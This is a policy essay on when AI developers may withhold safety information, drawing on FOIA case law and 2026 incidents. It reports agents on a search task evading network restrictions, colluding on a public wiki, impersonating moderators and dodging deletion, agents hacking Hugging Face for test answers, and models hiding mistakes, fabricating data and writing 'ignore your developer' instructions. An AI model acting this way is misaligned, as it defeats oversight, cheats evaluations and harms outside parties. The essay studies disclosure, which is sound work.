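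In *Public Citizen Health Research Group, Appellant, v. Food and Drug Administration*, Edwards (1983) wrote for a federal appeals court that the reports were not trade secrets. He held that a trade secret under the act must relate directly to how a company makes its product. The reports could still be confidential commercial information if releasing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In a footnote, Edwards quoted a law review article that defined such harm as "limited to harm flowing from the affirmative use of proprietary information by competitors". This excluded harm from the anger of customers or employees and from embarrassing publicity, such as reports that a company had violated safety laws.

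Yet most of the lens data stayed secret. The manufacturers had filed a long expert report and many depositions on competitive harm, and the consumer group had not rebutted them in the way court rules required. Edwards sent only seven documents back for the lower court to reconsider. Safety data can both embarrass a company and help its rivals, because a rival may learn which designs to avoid without paying for the trials. An AI developer could make the same argument about a report on why its model had begun to cheat on tests, especially if finding the cause took months.

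The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption describes several rulings that suggest how similar distinctions might work for AI. In 2001, an appeals court held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets, because they concern the finished product rather than how the company makes it. A similar distinction could be drawn between what a model does and how its developer trained it. In 1998, a trial court held that information about medical emergencies on airliners was not commercial just because they happened on commercial flights. In 2013, another trial court accepted that news of an investigation could hurt a company's reputation, but held that this did not make the information commercial.

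The Supreme Court rejected the test of substantial competitive harm in 2019. A newspaper, the Argus Leader, had requested store-level data on food stamps, and a grocers' trade association fought the release. Gorsuch (2019), in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Commercial information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Edwards's footnote now matters little, since a company that no longer has to prove competitive harm has no need to pass off embarrassment as competitive harm. The ruling also makes it easier for a company to keep hiding what it has always hidden.

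Harm still matters under the act because of a 2016 amendment. An agency may withhold information only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest" that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. *Foreseeable Harm* (Pollack and Singh, 2023) points out that the Supreme Court did not address the amendment because the Argus Leader's request predated it. The federal trial court in Washington has since required agencies to explain how a release would harm a protected interest, for example by doing "genuine harm" to the company's business and so discouraging others from giving the government similar information.

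The Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) was the first appeals court ruling on the question. A science writer had asked for records on the approval of a drug for a neuromuscular disease, and the FDA released more than 45,000 pages with some passages redacted. The court upheld the redactions. Companies must still show competitive harm, though it need not be substantial, according to Crowell & Moring's client note *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* (2022). But the court described the exemption as protecting the company's "commercial or financial interests", according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Aug. 5, 2022* (2022). A company could argue that those words cover sales lost through bad publicity. Edwards's line is still a good model for a rule about AI, but that possible argument makes it less secure as a statement of current law.

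All these cases concern records that the government already holds. The act doesn't require developers to hand over anything, and since 2019 it has given them a reason to ask for a promise of privacy before they volunteer information.

### Can evidence of wrongdoing be a trade secret?

A memo showing that managers ignored a failed safety test doesn't fit the federal definition of a trade secret well, because keeping it secret helps the company mainly by hiding it from customers and regulators, not from rivals who could use it. But the same file might contain test questions, code and a description of the training method, which the company could claim as trade secrets. An older, broader definition covers almost any information that gives a business an advantage. Edwards rejected that definition, but only for freedom-of-information cases. He quoted two scholars who thought that, strictly applied,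 it would make virtually all unpublished safety tests trade secrets.

An employee who takes such a file out of the building risks a lawsuit and possibly prosecution, because the theft of trade secrets has been a federal crime since 1996. Under an exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, without liability under federal or state trade secret law. The exception also covers court filings made under seal. An employer that fails to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't collect punitive damages or legal fees under the act from an employee it did not tell.

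This immunity is narrower than the purpose ban. It applies only to suspected lawbreaking, and much could go wrong at an AI developer without anyone breaking a law. It also doesn't protect an employee who sends the file to a newspaper. Still, Congress has accepted that even a genuine trade secret, one that would pass any harm test, does not entitle a company to hide a crime from the authorities. Employees' reports are only one possible check on a developer, but a broader rule could usefully distinguish between telling officials and telling the public.

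### Which parts of the rule carry over

The duty to identify the damage carries over best to companies. A developer can say what a thief or a rival would do with a particular passage, and someone else can check whether that is plausible. Edwards refused to accept "conclusory and generalized allegations" of harm from companies, a standard about as demanding as the one the order sets for officials. The duty to separate dangerous passages from harmless ones should carry over too. The 2016 amendment already requires agencies to take reasonable steps to do this with the records they hold, including those from companies.

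The ban on using secrecy to prevent embarrassment can also apply to a developer, if it covers only information about risks to people outside the company. The competition clause needs rewriting so that a developer may withhold information a rival could use to build a better model, but may not withhold information just because customers or investors would leave if they knew it. "National security" is too narrow as the only other ground for secrecy, because instructions for getting around a model's safeguards could help a lone poisoner with no connection to a foreign state.

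The general presumption of openness doesn't transfer to companies, which may keep most of their business private without giving a reason. The order's instruction to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt is also hard to impose on a company, because a trade secret disclosed by mistake can't be made secret again. Officials follow the order because the President can discipline or dismiss them, but a developer's managers answer to its board and shareholders, who may want an embarrassing document kept secret even more than the managers do. A rule for developers would therefore need a statute behind it, or at least a promise that someone outside the company could enforce.

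## Which harms would justify withholding, and how would the test run?

A test of what AI developers may withhold needs a definition of harm broader than damage to national security. The most workable definition also includes harm to public safety, loss of other people's privacy and loss of competitive know-how, but it needs limits or it would cover nearly everything. The test would still apply only to information about risks to people outside the company.

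### Three definitions of harm

A narrow definition of harm counts only damage to national security, as the classification order does. A middle definition adds public safety and other people's privacy, and a wide one also adds the loss of competitive know-how. They would treat five kinds of information roughly like this:

| | Narrow: national security | Middle: adds public safety and privacy | Wide: adds competitive know-how |
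|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Withhold if a hostile state or terrorist group could do serious damage with them | Withhold if anyone could hurt people with them | Withhold |
| Weapons-relevant test results | Withhold details that would help someone make a weapon that threatens the country | The same, plus details useful for smaller attacks | The same, plus testing methods a rival could copy |
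| Safeguard details | Withhold only if getting around the safeguard would threaten national security | Withhold ways around any safeguard that protects people | The same, plus how the developer built the safeguard |
| Training methods | Publish, unless they would help a hostile state | Publish, unless they would help someone build a dangerous model | Withhold |
| Incident reports | Publish nearly everything, including names | Remove private names and usable attack details | Also remove know-how, which may include much of the cause |

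The narrow definition would force developers to disclose ordinary trade secrets. For example, the weights of a small model that couldn't help anyone attack a country still bear on risk, because outside researchers who had them could test the model far more thoroughly. The developer would therefore have to give away the product it sells.

The government can manage with a narrow definition because classification is only one of its grounds for secrecy. Varadarajan points out in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that the Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions. One covers classified records, and others cover business secrets and personal privacy. A company that copied only the classification rule would have no grounds for keeping a user's medical questions out of an incident report.

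The narrow definition could also let developers withhold too much. The order's list of topics includes economic and technological matters that relate to national security. If the American lead over China counts as one of these, a developer could argue that nearly any good training method qualifies.

The middle definition deals better with weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which gives test results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shows how much a developer can publish, including alarming results, without giving much help to a poisoner. Anthropic reported that experts who probed the model for help with chemical weapons rated that help at or near a specialist's level, and it listed weaknesses such as errors in arithmetic. It also described an exercise in defending crops against an imaginary engineered disease, where every team used the model and two of the three teams of general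 biologists beat all three teams of specialists.

Safeguards are a harder case, because a developer can claim that any description of a safeguard helps people get around it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts that hiding how a system works can slow an attacker down, but warns against relying on this as the main protection, since an attacker may find a flaw that nobody has published. By that reasoning, a developer could withhold the exact wording that defeats a filter, but not the fact that the filter fails one time in fifty. The public also has a good reason to know if the filter works only while its design is secret.

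A developer could also stretch "public safety" to cover the public's reaction. AI Frontiers notes that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. A developer might argue that bad news about AI would bring crippling regulation, that this would delay useful medicines, and that people would die as a result. Each step could be true, but accepting the argument would let a company hide any accident serious enough to alarm people. So the harm should have to come from someone using the information to do damage, not from people drawing conclusions from it.

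The broad definition of a trade secret that Edwards rejected protects trade secrets, but it could cover nearly everything. As quoted in the Justice Department's guide, it extends to any "compilation of information" that helps a business compete. A list of a model's failures would fit if it took months to compile and rivals would want it.

A dispute over helicopters and aircraft engines suggests how this might go wrong. In 2004, two reporters asked the Pentagon for records of quality problems at Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney. The companies objected that rivals would use the records to discredit them with foreign customers and could also learn how they built and inspected their products. Sikorsky argued that this know-how was "inextricably intertwined" with the quality information. Henderson (2010), in *United Technologies Corporation v. United States Department of Defense*, followed Edwards's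 1983 ruling and refused to count the harm of being discredited. But the records seemed to reveal where particular parts were located and when inspections took place, and the Pentagon had not explained why that was harmless, so the court sent the case back.

Courts have not entirely given up the distinction since the Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test. Varadarajan describes a 2023 case in which the Bureau of Prisons withheld the names of companies that supplied an execution drug. A lower court accepted that the names were commercial information because bad publicity could cost the suppliers business. The appeals court disagreed, holding that information must be commercial in itself.

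The wide definition seems the most realistic of the three, but only with two limits. The first, from Edwards, is that a rival must be able to use the information itself, not just the bad publicity. The second is that competition should justify withholding how a developer trained a model, but not what the model did, how serious it was, or whether the developer has fixed the cause.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, draw a similar line for non-public reports. They would send training details only to governments, but would also share incidents and near misses with other developers and independent experts. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a technique for making a model behave well is both a safety measure and part of what makes the product good.

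### When the harm is that rivals speed up

Developers sometimes argue that helping rivals is dangerous. Anthropic, for example, worries about "accelerating other AI developers" that may build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. This fear is reasonable, but it also strongly favors the commercial interests of a company that sells AI.

Under the middle definition, how much a developer may withhold depends almost entirely on whether this argument counts. If it does, the developer may withhold most of its training methods on safety grounds, and the middle definition becomes about as broad as the wide one. Under the wide definition, the developer could withhold those methods anyway, but it could still use the argument to avoid the second limit. For example, a purely commercial reason wouldn't be enough to hide that its model now does most of its research, because that is a fact about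 what the model does. The developer might instead say that rivals would race harder if they knew.

One way to separate the two reasons is to ask whether the developer would share the information with a rival whose safeguards were as good as its own. If it would refuse, its reason is at least partly commercial. Another way is to ask whether the developer slows its own work. A company that fears the overall pace of AI development has a reason to do so, and if it only slows other companies, its fear deserves less weight.

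The rival's identity also matters. AI Frontiers lists "rival AI companies, hackers, and America's geopolitical adversaries" together as groups from which unreleased models should be protected. But a hacker might use a stolen method to commit crimes, whereas an American competitor would probably use it to sell a better chatbot. A developer that claims a safety reason should have to say which kind of rival it means and what that rival would do. If it can't, the reason should count as commercial and both limits should apply.

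### The steps

A developer that wanted to withhold something would go through seven steps, most of them adapted from Obama's order:

1. Name the item. This means a particular passage, figure or file, not the whole report. Several harmless facts can count as one item if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone, which is how the order treats compilations.
2. Describe the harm and how disclosure would cause it. The developer says who would use the item, what they would do with it, and why they need it. "Bad actors could benefit" is not enough.
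3. Ask what is already public. If a published paper explains the same trick, hiding it again prevents little. Under the order, a leak does not automatically end a secret, and there is some sense in this, because confirming a rumor can do further harm. A developer could rely on that reason too, but it would have to say what the confirmation would add.
4. Apply the purpose ban. The developer asks whether it would have withheld the item if the item were not embarrassing. If the honest answer is no, someone with no stake in the embarrassment should redo the second step.
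5. Cut as little as possible. Often the developer can remove one line, round a number, or replace a name with a description.
6. Mark the cut and give the reason. The order lets officials leave out the reason if stating it would give the secret away, and a developer would sometimes need the same exception. But readers should nearly always be able to see that something is missing.
7. Set a review date. This can be a day or an event. Hall and colleagues describe how security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish it. The fix is a natural review date for anything an attacker could use.

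The steps don't cover cases where the harm is real but small and the public badly needs the information. A developer could weigh the harm against the public's need, as senior officials could under Carter's order, but few would do so voluntarily.

### An invented incident report

In a hypothetical incident, a chain of garden centers asks a developer's AI agent to cut the cost of its rented servers. The agent finds an unknown flaw in a remote-login program that thousands of other businesses use. It gives itself administrator powers and switches off the alarms that would have stopped it. An employee notices within the hour and reverses the changes. No data leaks, and nobody loses money. The developer would rather not publish four items in its internal report: a detail of the exploit, a training method, the customer's name, and a manager's warning that the developer ignored.

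The exploit detail consists of the exact commands the agent used. A criminal could copy them to break into any business that runs the program, and nobody has published the flaw. The developer may therefore withhold the commands and the program's name under the middle and wide definitions, and under the narrow one if the program protects something important enough. The developer must still publish that the agent used an unknown flaw to gain powers nobody had given it, and should review the decision to withhold when the program's makers release a fix.

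The training method explains why the agent misbehaved. An automatic grader had rewarded agents for finishing quickly, without checking how they got access to anything. A rival could use the details to train faster agents, so the wide definition lets the developer withhold them, while under the other two it would probably have to publish the method. But AI researchers already know that a poorly designed grader can reward bad shortcuts, so the developer can publish that general cause, and whether it has corrected the grader, without helping a rival much. It might reconsider withholding the rest after a year, or sooner if someone else publishes the method.

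The customer's name is a matter of privacy, though a chain of shops has a weaker claim to privacy than a person does. The developer would have to publish the name under the narrow definition, but could write "a retail company" under the other two, and readers would lose almost nothing. Obama's version of the purpose ban is slightly too broad here, because it forbids secrecy that spares any person or organization embarrassment, even an innocent customer. A version for developers should cover only those who share responsibility for the risk. That would include the garden centers if they had ignored the developer's advice and switched off a safeguard.

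Six weeks earlier, the manager of the testing team had warned in writing that the agent had done something similar in a trial, and the head of product released it anyway. Neither an attacker nor a rival could use this information. The company's lawyers might object that disclosing it would help someone sue, but the purpose ban should exclude that kind of reason. The Atomic Energy Commission gave the same reason for hiding its experiments on patients.

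A better objection is that managers will stop writing warnings down if they expect to read them in the news. This harm doesn't fit the second step neatly, because nobody would be misusing the warning, but losing written warnings could make the company less safe. The developer might reasonably leave out the names and the manager's exact words. It should still publish when the warning came, what it was about, and that the company released the agent anyway. The result for this item is the same under all three definitions.

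### What if the motives are mixed?

Few developers will withhold something only because it is embarrassing. Even in the invented case, the company would probably be glad to have the exploit commands left out of the report because that would help its reputation. So the purpose ban needs a standard for mixed motives.

If the ban applied only when embarrassment was the sole motive, any minor security reason would excuse withholding information, and hardly anyone would break the ban.

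Asking for the main motive comes closer to what people mean by a cover-up, but it is hard to apply to a company, where an engineer, a lawyer and a press officer may all have approved the same cut for different reasons. Whatever the main motive was, the exploit commands would still be dangerous to publish.

It seems better to ask whether the developer would have withheld the item if it were not embarrassing. A reviewer can look for evidence in how the company treats similar information that makes it look good. Suppose the invented developer had explained its new training method in a blog post two months earlier, when the method raised its agents' scores. If the developer called the method a trade secret after it caused an incident, that claim would be hard to believe.

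This standard has a weakness too, because a company that hides everything, good and bad, passes it easily. The harm test has to rule out that kind of secrecy, which is one reason to apply it first.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave one combined reason for leaving out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method: "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The day after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

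By his own account, most of these omissions would have had weak support under the middle definition in 2023. Most would probably have been acceptable under the wide definition, since rivals could have used the details. But OpenAI would have failed the first two steps under any definition, because one sentence covered at least five things and a reader can't tell which of them was supposed to be dangerous.

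Some people suggested a possible third motive, that OpenAI was hiding its training data because the data included copyrighted work and could bring lawsuits. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. His answer is fairly persuasive under the "without the embarrassment" standard. OpenAI also kept the model's size secret, though the size raises no copyright problem, so it might well have kept the data secret anyway. But Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. A yes or no would have taught a rival almost nothing, so a need to protect know-how can't explain his silence.

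Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI was much more careful about what it withheld. It published a chart of how a model's errors fall as developers use more computing power to train it, but rescaled the computing-power axis so that GPT-4's total was 1, which let readers study the trend without learning the actual total. OpenAI also promised to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against openness.

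Such omissions were still common three years later. In *Behold Mythos!* (2026), the newsletter The Batch listed the size, design, training data and training methods of Anthropic's newest models as undisclosed.

### Anthropic's hidden limits

Anthropic released one of those models, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June 2026. If a user asked it for help with hacking or dangerous biology, a less capable model would answer and the user would see a notice. Fable would also give less effective help with building frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, but these limits would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card quoted in Willison (2026), *10th June 2026*. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It has since revised the card.

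Although Anthropic was limiting help here rather than withholding a document, it also withheld from each affected user the fact that it had deliberately weakened the answer. A researcher who got a poor answer might have abandoned a good idea because of it.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy itself, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and critics began attacking it within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The next day, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

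Anthropic kept the limits themselves and has given several reasons for them. In the system card, it cited the danger of speeding up less careful developers and noted that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson later cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that the limits would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

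The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic would have imposed these limits if it had no competitors to hold back. It had raised the safety worry in a risk report in February, four months before the release, which suggests that it didn't invent the worry to justify the limits. But the limits it described depend on what a user asks for, so they would presumably also stop a rival with excellent safeguards. Anthropic was setting up a program to give vetted users fuller access for biology, but it mentioned no such exception when it explained the AI-development limits. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), allowed that the motive might be "a little from column A, a little from column B", and considered it legitimate either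 way.

Hiding the limits from users needed its own justification, and Anthropic gave one in a statement quoted in *11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly and block few innocent requests by mistake. That is a real harm with a plausible cause, and it would pass the second step. But Anthropic was already showing users its limits on hacking and biology, where probing could be at least as dangerous, so it is hard to see why only the limits on AI development had to be secret.

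Embarrassment doesn't seem to have been the motive, so a ban on hiding it would have made no difference. The sixth step would have mattered, because it requires a developer to mark each cut and give a reason. Anthropic now does roughly that. Users of its apps see when a request goes to the weaker model, and programmers who connect to Fable directly get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that with this change it may block more innocent requests while it refines the limits.

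## Should developers disclose incidents that embarrass them but did little damage?

Developers should usually disclose an embarrassing incident if it reveals something about the risks their models pose to other people, even if it did little damage. The amount of damage depends partly on luck, so it is a poor guide to what outsiders should know. Developers may need to leave out technical details or wait until someone has fixed a flaw.

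Under the classification rule, an official who wants secrecy has to show that disclosure would do harm. Companies often reverse this burden by asking whether the event did enough harm to require an announcement, and they say nothing if it didn't. The two approaches give opposite answers when an incident did little harm and disclosing it would also do little harm.

### A breach that OpenAI kept to itself

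In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board that April. The public found out in July 2024, when the New York Times reported the breach.

According to the newspaper's sources, the executives had decided against an announcement because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. OpenAI did not tell the FBI.

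These are reasons to think that the breach did little damage, but they don't explain what damage an announcement would have done. OpenAI could have had a good reason to wait until it had closed the gap, since the news might have attracted other hackers. After that, it could have published the date of the breach and the kind of information the hacker took, while keeping the designs secret as know-how.

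The breach also mattered to people outside the company, at least if AI designs are dangerous in the wrong hands. Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the breach, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. Outsiders couldn't join that dispute, or check the executives' belief about who the hacker was, because they didn't know about the breach.

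OpenAI may not have been trying to avoid embarrassment. In March 2023, it published an account of a bug that may have shown some ChatGPT subscribers' billing details to other users, which was at least as embarrassing as the forum breach. The bug affected customers and the forum breach did not, so OpenAI may have been following the usual corporate standard of disclosing incidents that affect customers. In that case, the purpose ban would not have applied, but the harm test would still have required an announcement.

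### The wiki incident

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing used public wikis to cheat on a task. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the evidence on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which reports about 18,000 posts. Some press reports give lower figures, partly because they cover only the main site, DSEwiki, which had roughly 17,000 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

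The task was to look up answers on the web against the clock, usually in five rounds. OpenAI let the agents read the web but tried to stop them from writing to it. They found a way to write anyway and settled on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed these events:

- 11 May: an agent first tries to edit a public wiki.
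- 24 May: agents make their first successful post on DSEwiki. They begin by listing links that are useful for their tasks.
- 16 June: activity jumps. Agents start writing to each other directly and cheating together.
- 19 June: an agent works out that a moderator is deleting pages from A to Z. It creates a backup with a name beginning ZZZ, which the moderator would reach late.
- 20 June: an agent posts a way around OpenAI's network restrictions. Fourteen minutes later, another agent replies that it worked.
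- 21 June: visitors from OpenAI-related internet addresses first appear on the wiki.
- 22 June: the posting stops, except for a little activity on 1 and 2 July.
- 26 June: visitors come from 33 OpenAI-related addresses.

The agents also impersonated the site's moderators, tried to predict future questions, and tried to work out when OpenAI would end their sessions. They seem to have done little damage beyond wasting a moderator's time.

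The researchers infer from the visits that OpenAI discovered the posts around 21 June and probably stopped them. In Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two people familiar with the matter gave a later date, saying that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the July break-in at Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if the employees who saw the wiki in June didn't tell senior officials until later.

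Four people also told Reuters that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of such activity. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and said it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen. But Gizmodo pointed out that sources had told Reuters that OpenAI already knew about the incident itself.

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said such cases needed more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be reported in publications such as system cards, the documents that developers release with new models. OpenAI had seen the wiki as another example of behavior it had already described.

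This explanation is partly convincing. OpenAI had already published a candid report on a misaligned internal model that it took offline while it built new safeguards. Mowshowitz praised the report and wrote that OpenAI kept it off its official account for fear that people would take it for hype. Evidently a model's bad behavior can advertise the model's capabilities as well as embarrass its developer.

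But OpenAI passed up an obvious chance to mention the wiki. In late August, it published a long account of the Hugging Face break-in, where it reported finding "rare cases" of agents in training communicating through side channels. It gave an example that it called hypothetical but "highly representative of the behavior we saw". It did not disclose there that agents had left thousands of messages on a real website. OpenAI's spokesperson said the wiki activity didn't belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and the researchers agree that a different group of agents was probably responsible.

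Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the episode a cover-up. He points out that OpenAI also left the wiki out of its reply to a letter from Congress on 31 August, although he reads one of the questions as clearly asking about such events. He would still let OpenAI redact details to protect its intellectual property.

Under the test, OpenAI could have withheld how the agents got around its restrictions, and perhaps the wiki's name until its owner had dealt with the problem. It would still have had to publish that agents on an ordinary search task had posted on outside sites, cheated together and shared ways past its controls, with rough dates and numbers. An attacker or a rival could do very little with that information. A reviewer could conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident without deciding whether it also broke the purpose ban, which depends largely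 on what Reuters' anonymous sources saw.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in much sooner. Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked the platform to look for the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

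OpenAI disclosed its part quickly, but Hugging Face had already said publicly that someone had attacked it. OpenAI could have hidden only its own part, which would have meant hiding it from the victim. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had noticed the attack.

It does help with two objections to early disclosure. The first is that other companies need time to fix their software. Some of the flaws the agents used were unknown to the software's makers, and criminals could have used them too if OpenAI had published them at once. OpenAI notified one of the makers, JFrog, privately. This objection justifies delaying a description of the flaw, but seldom news of the incident. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July and held the full technical report until 26 August. A slow software maker also shouldn't be able to delay publication forever. OpenAI's policy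 on flaws in other people's software allows it, in certain circumstances, to tell government security bodies or the public without the maker's consent.

The second objection is that early accounts may be wrong, and that corrections reach fewer people than the original news. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, nobody had publicly connected it with OpenAI. The incomplete account was still useful, and may have helped OpenAI make the connection four days later. A developer can reduce the risk of error by stating as fact only what it knows and marking the rest as uncertain.

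OpenAI also let in two external evaluators, METR and Redwood Research. According to Redwood Research, three of their staff worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, without payment from OpenAI. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property. The investigators concentrated on the week of the attack, and earlier incidents from training were outside their scope, so they were unlikely to find the wiki.

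### What near misses can teach

The best-known argument for reporting incidents in which nobody got hurt comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding the controller's clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

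Something similar happened within OpenAI. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal server, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with an outage of that server in early July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. Staff rebuilt the server and restarted the hacking tests, and the agents made a new board and attacked Hugging Face. A good internal memo might have been enough, since the warning only had to reach another part of the company. But a team that has to prepare a public report would almost have to tell its own leaders.

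Mowshowitz quotes Von Arx as doubting that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had publicly disclosed the wiki incident. She may be right, but this is hard to establish. The OpenAI employees who visited the wiki already knew what an announcement would have revealed. Public criticism might have pushed OpenAI to search for other message boards, but the company would have had less than three weeks to find them.

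People also learned from the wiki incident that agents could work around their restrictions and collude even when they had only been asked to look things up. The more damaging break-in at Hugging Face couldn't have taught them this, because the agents there were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so it was easy to blame the test.

Other developers could learn from the case once it was public. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, discussed it in his newsletter three days after the researchers published (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). He wrote that agents' ability to invent ways of communicating was among the things that most worried him about both incidents.

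### OpenAI's reporting process

OpenAI announced a voluntary process for reporting misalignment on 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe it, any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and place on one of three tracks:

- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
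- It publishes a case that needs a minor investigation within twelve business days.
- Larger investigations, which will generally be complex cases involving third parties, take longer.

OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also delay details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations (responsible disclosure usually means giving someone time to fix a flaw). Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can take it to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

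This process does much to return the burden of justification to those who want secrecy. OpenAI says it favors transparency even when it is unsure whether an incident matters, so a lack of damage should no longer be a reason for silence. Most of the permitted delays are meant to prevent harm that disclosure could do. A legal obligation is a fair reason for delay if it means a court order or a promise to protect a customer's data, but fear of a lawsuit should not count. The appeal is the weakest part of the process because the final decision rests with the people who have the most to lose from bad news.

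The process might not have made much difference to the wiki incident. If someone had flagged the wiki on 22 June, the six-day track would have required OpenAI to publish by 30 June, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face. The twelve-day deadline would have fallen around when the attack began. But because the wiki belonged to a third party, the case could easily have ended up on the slowest track.

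OpenAI published six incidents along with the process. The right-hand column below applies the test to them:

| What the models did | What OpenAI could withhold |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. | Any exact wording that could help someone defeat a model's safeguards |
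| During training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. | Details of the training method |
| A model searched for access keys that other people had exposed online, and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. | The keys and their owners' names |
| Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. | The material and anything that identifies the user |
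| Models used an internal software store to exchange requests and answers during training. | Flaws in the store's software until its maker fixes them |
| Agents put a workbook on public sites so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files. | The workbook's contents |

None of these details would justify hiding the whole incident. The second case is the hardest to judge, because it happened in training and exposed nobody outside OpenAI to immediate danger. But people rely on the finished model for their work, so they have an interest in knowing that it had tried to hide mistakes.

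Some of the incidents look minor, and if every developer published every stray upload, a serious report might get lost among thousands of trivial ones. Developers could mostly avoid this by grouping similar cases and giving a count. They could report a case promptly and separately if a model got around a restriction, reached someone else's systems or hid what it had done. Those categories depend on what the model did, so a developer couldn't dismiss an incident just because luck had limited the damage. The wiki incident would have fit all three categories.

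Delay is a bigger concern. OpenAI said the six reports covered behavior it had "observed in the last six months", but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. Both could be right if OpenAI didn't notice the October incident until later. A deadline that started when an employee flagged the incident would then not have shortened the time it went unnoticed.

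Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has met its deadlines since then, because they would need to know when someone flagged each case and which track it went on. At least one later case became public through the work of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. On 5 October, the foundation said that it had searched its own sites for traces of OpenAI's agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data, and said only that it believed the agents were OpenAI's. That careful wording is a good example of how to publish before every fact is certain.

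Wikimedia's statement came 13 business days after OpenAI announced its process, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline. OpenAI may not have known about the activity, or may have put it on the slowest track. Bot Mutiny also reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. Neither case was among the six OpenAI published in September.

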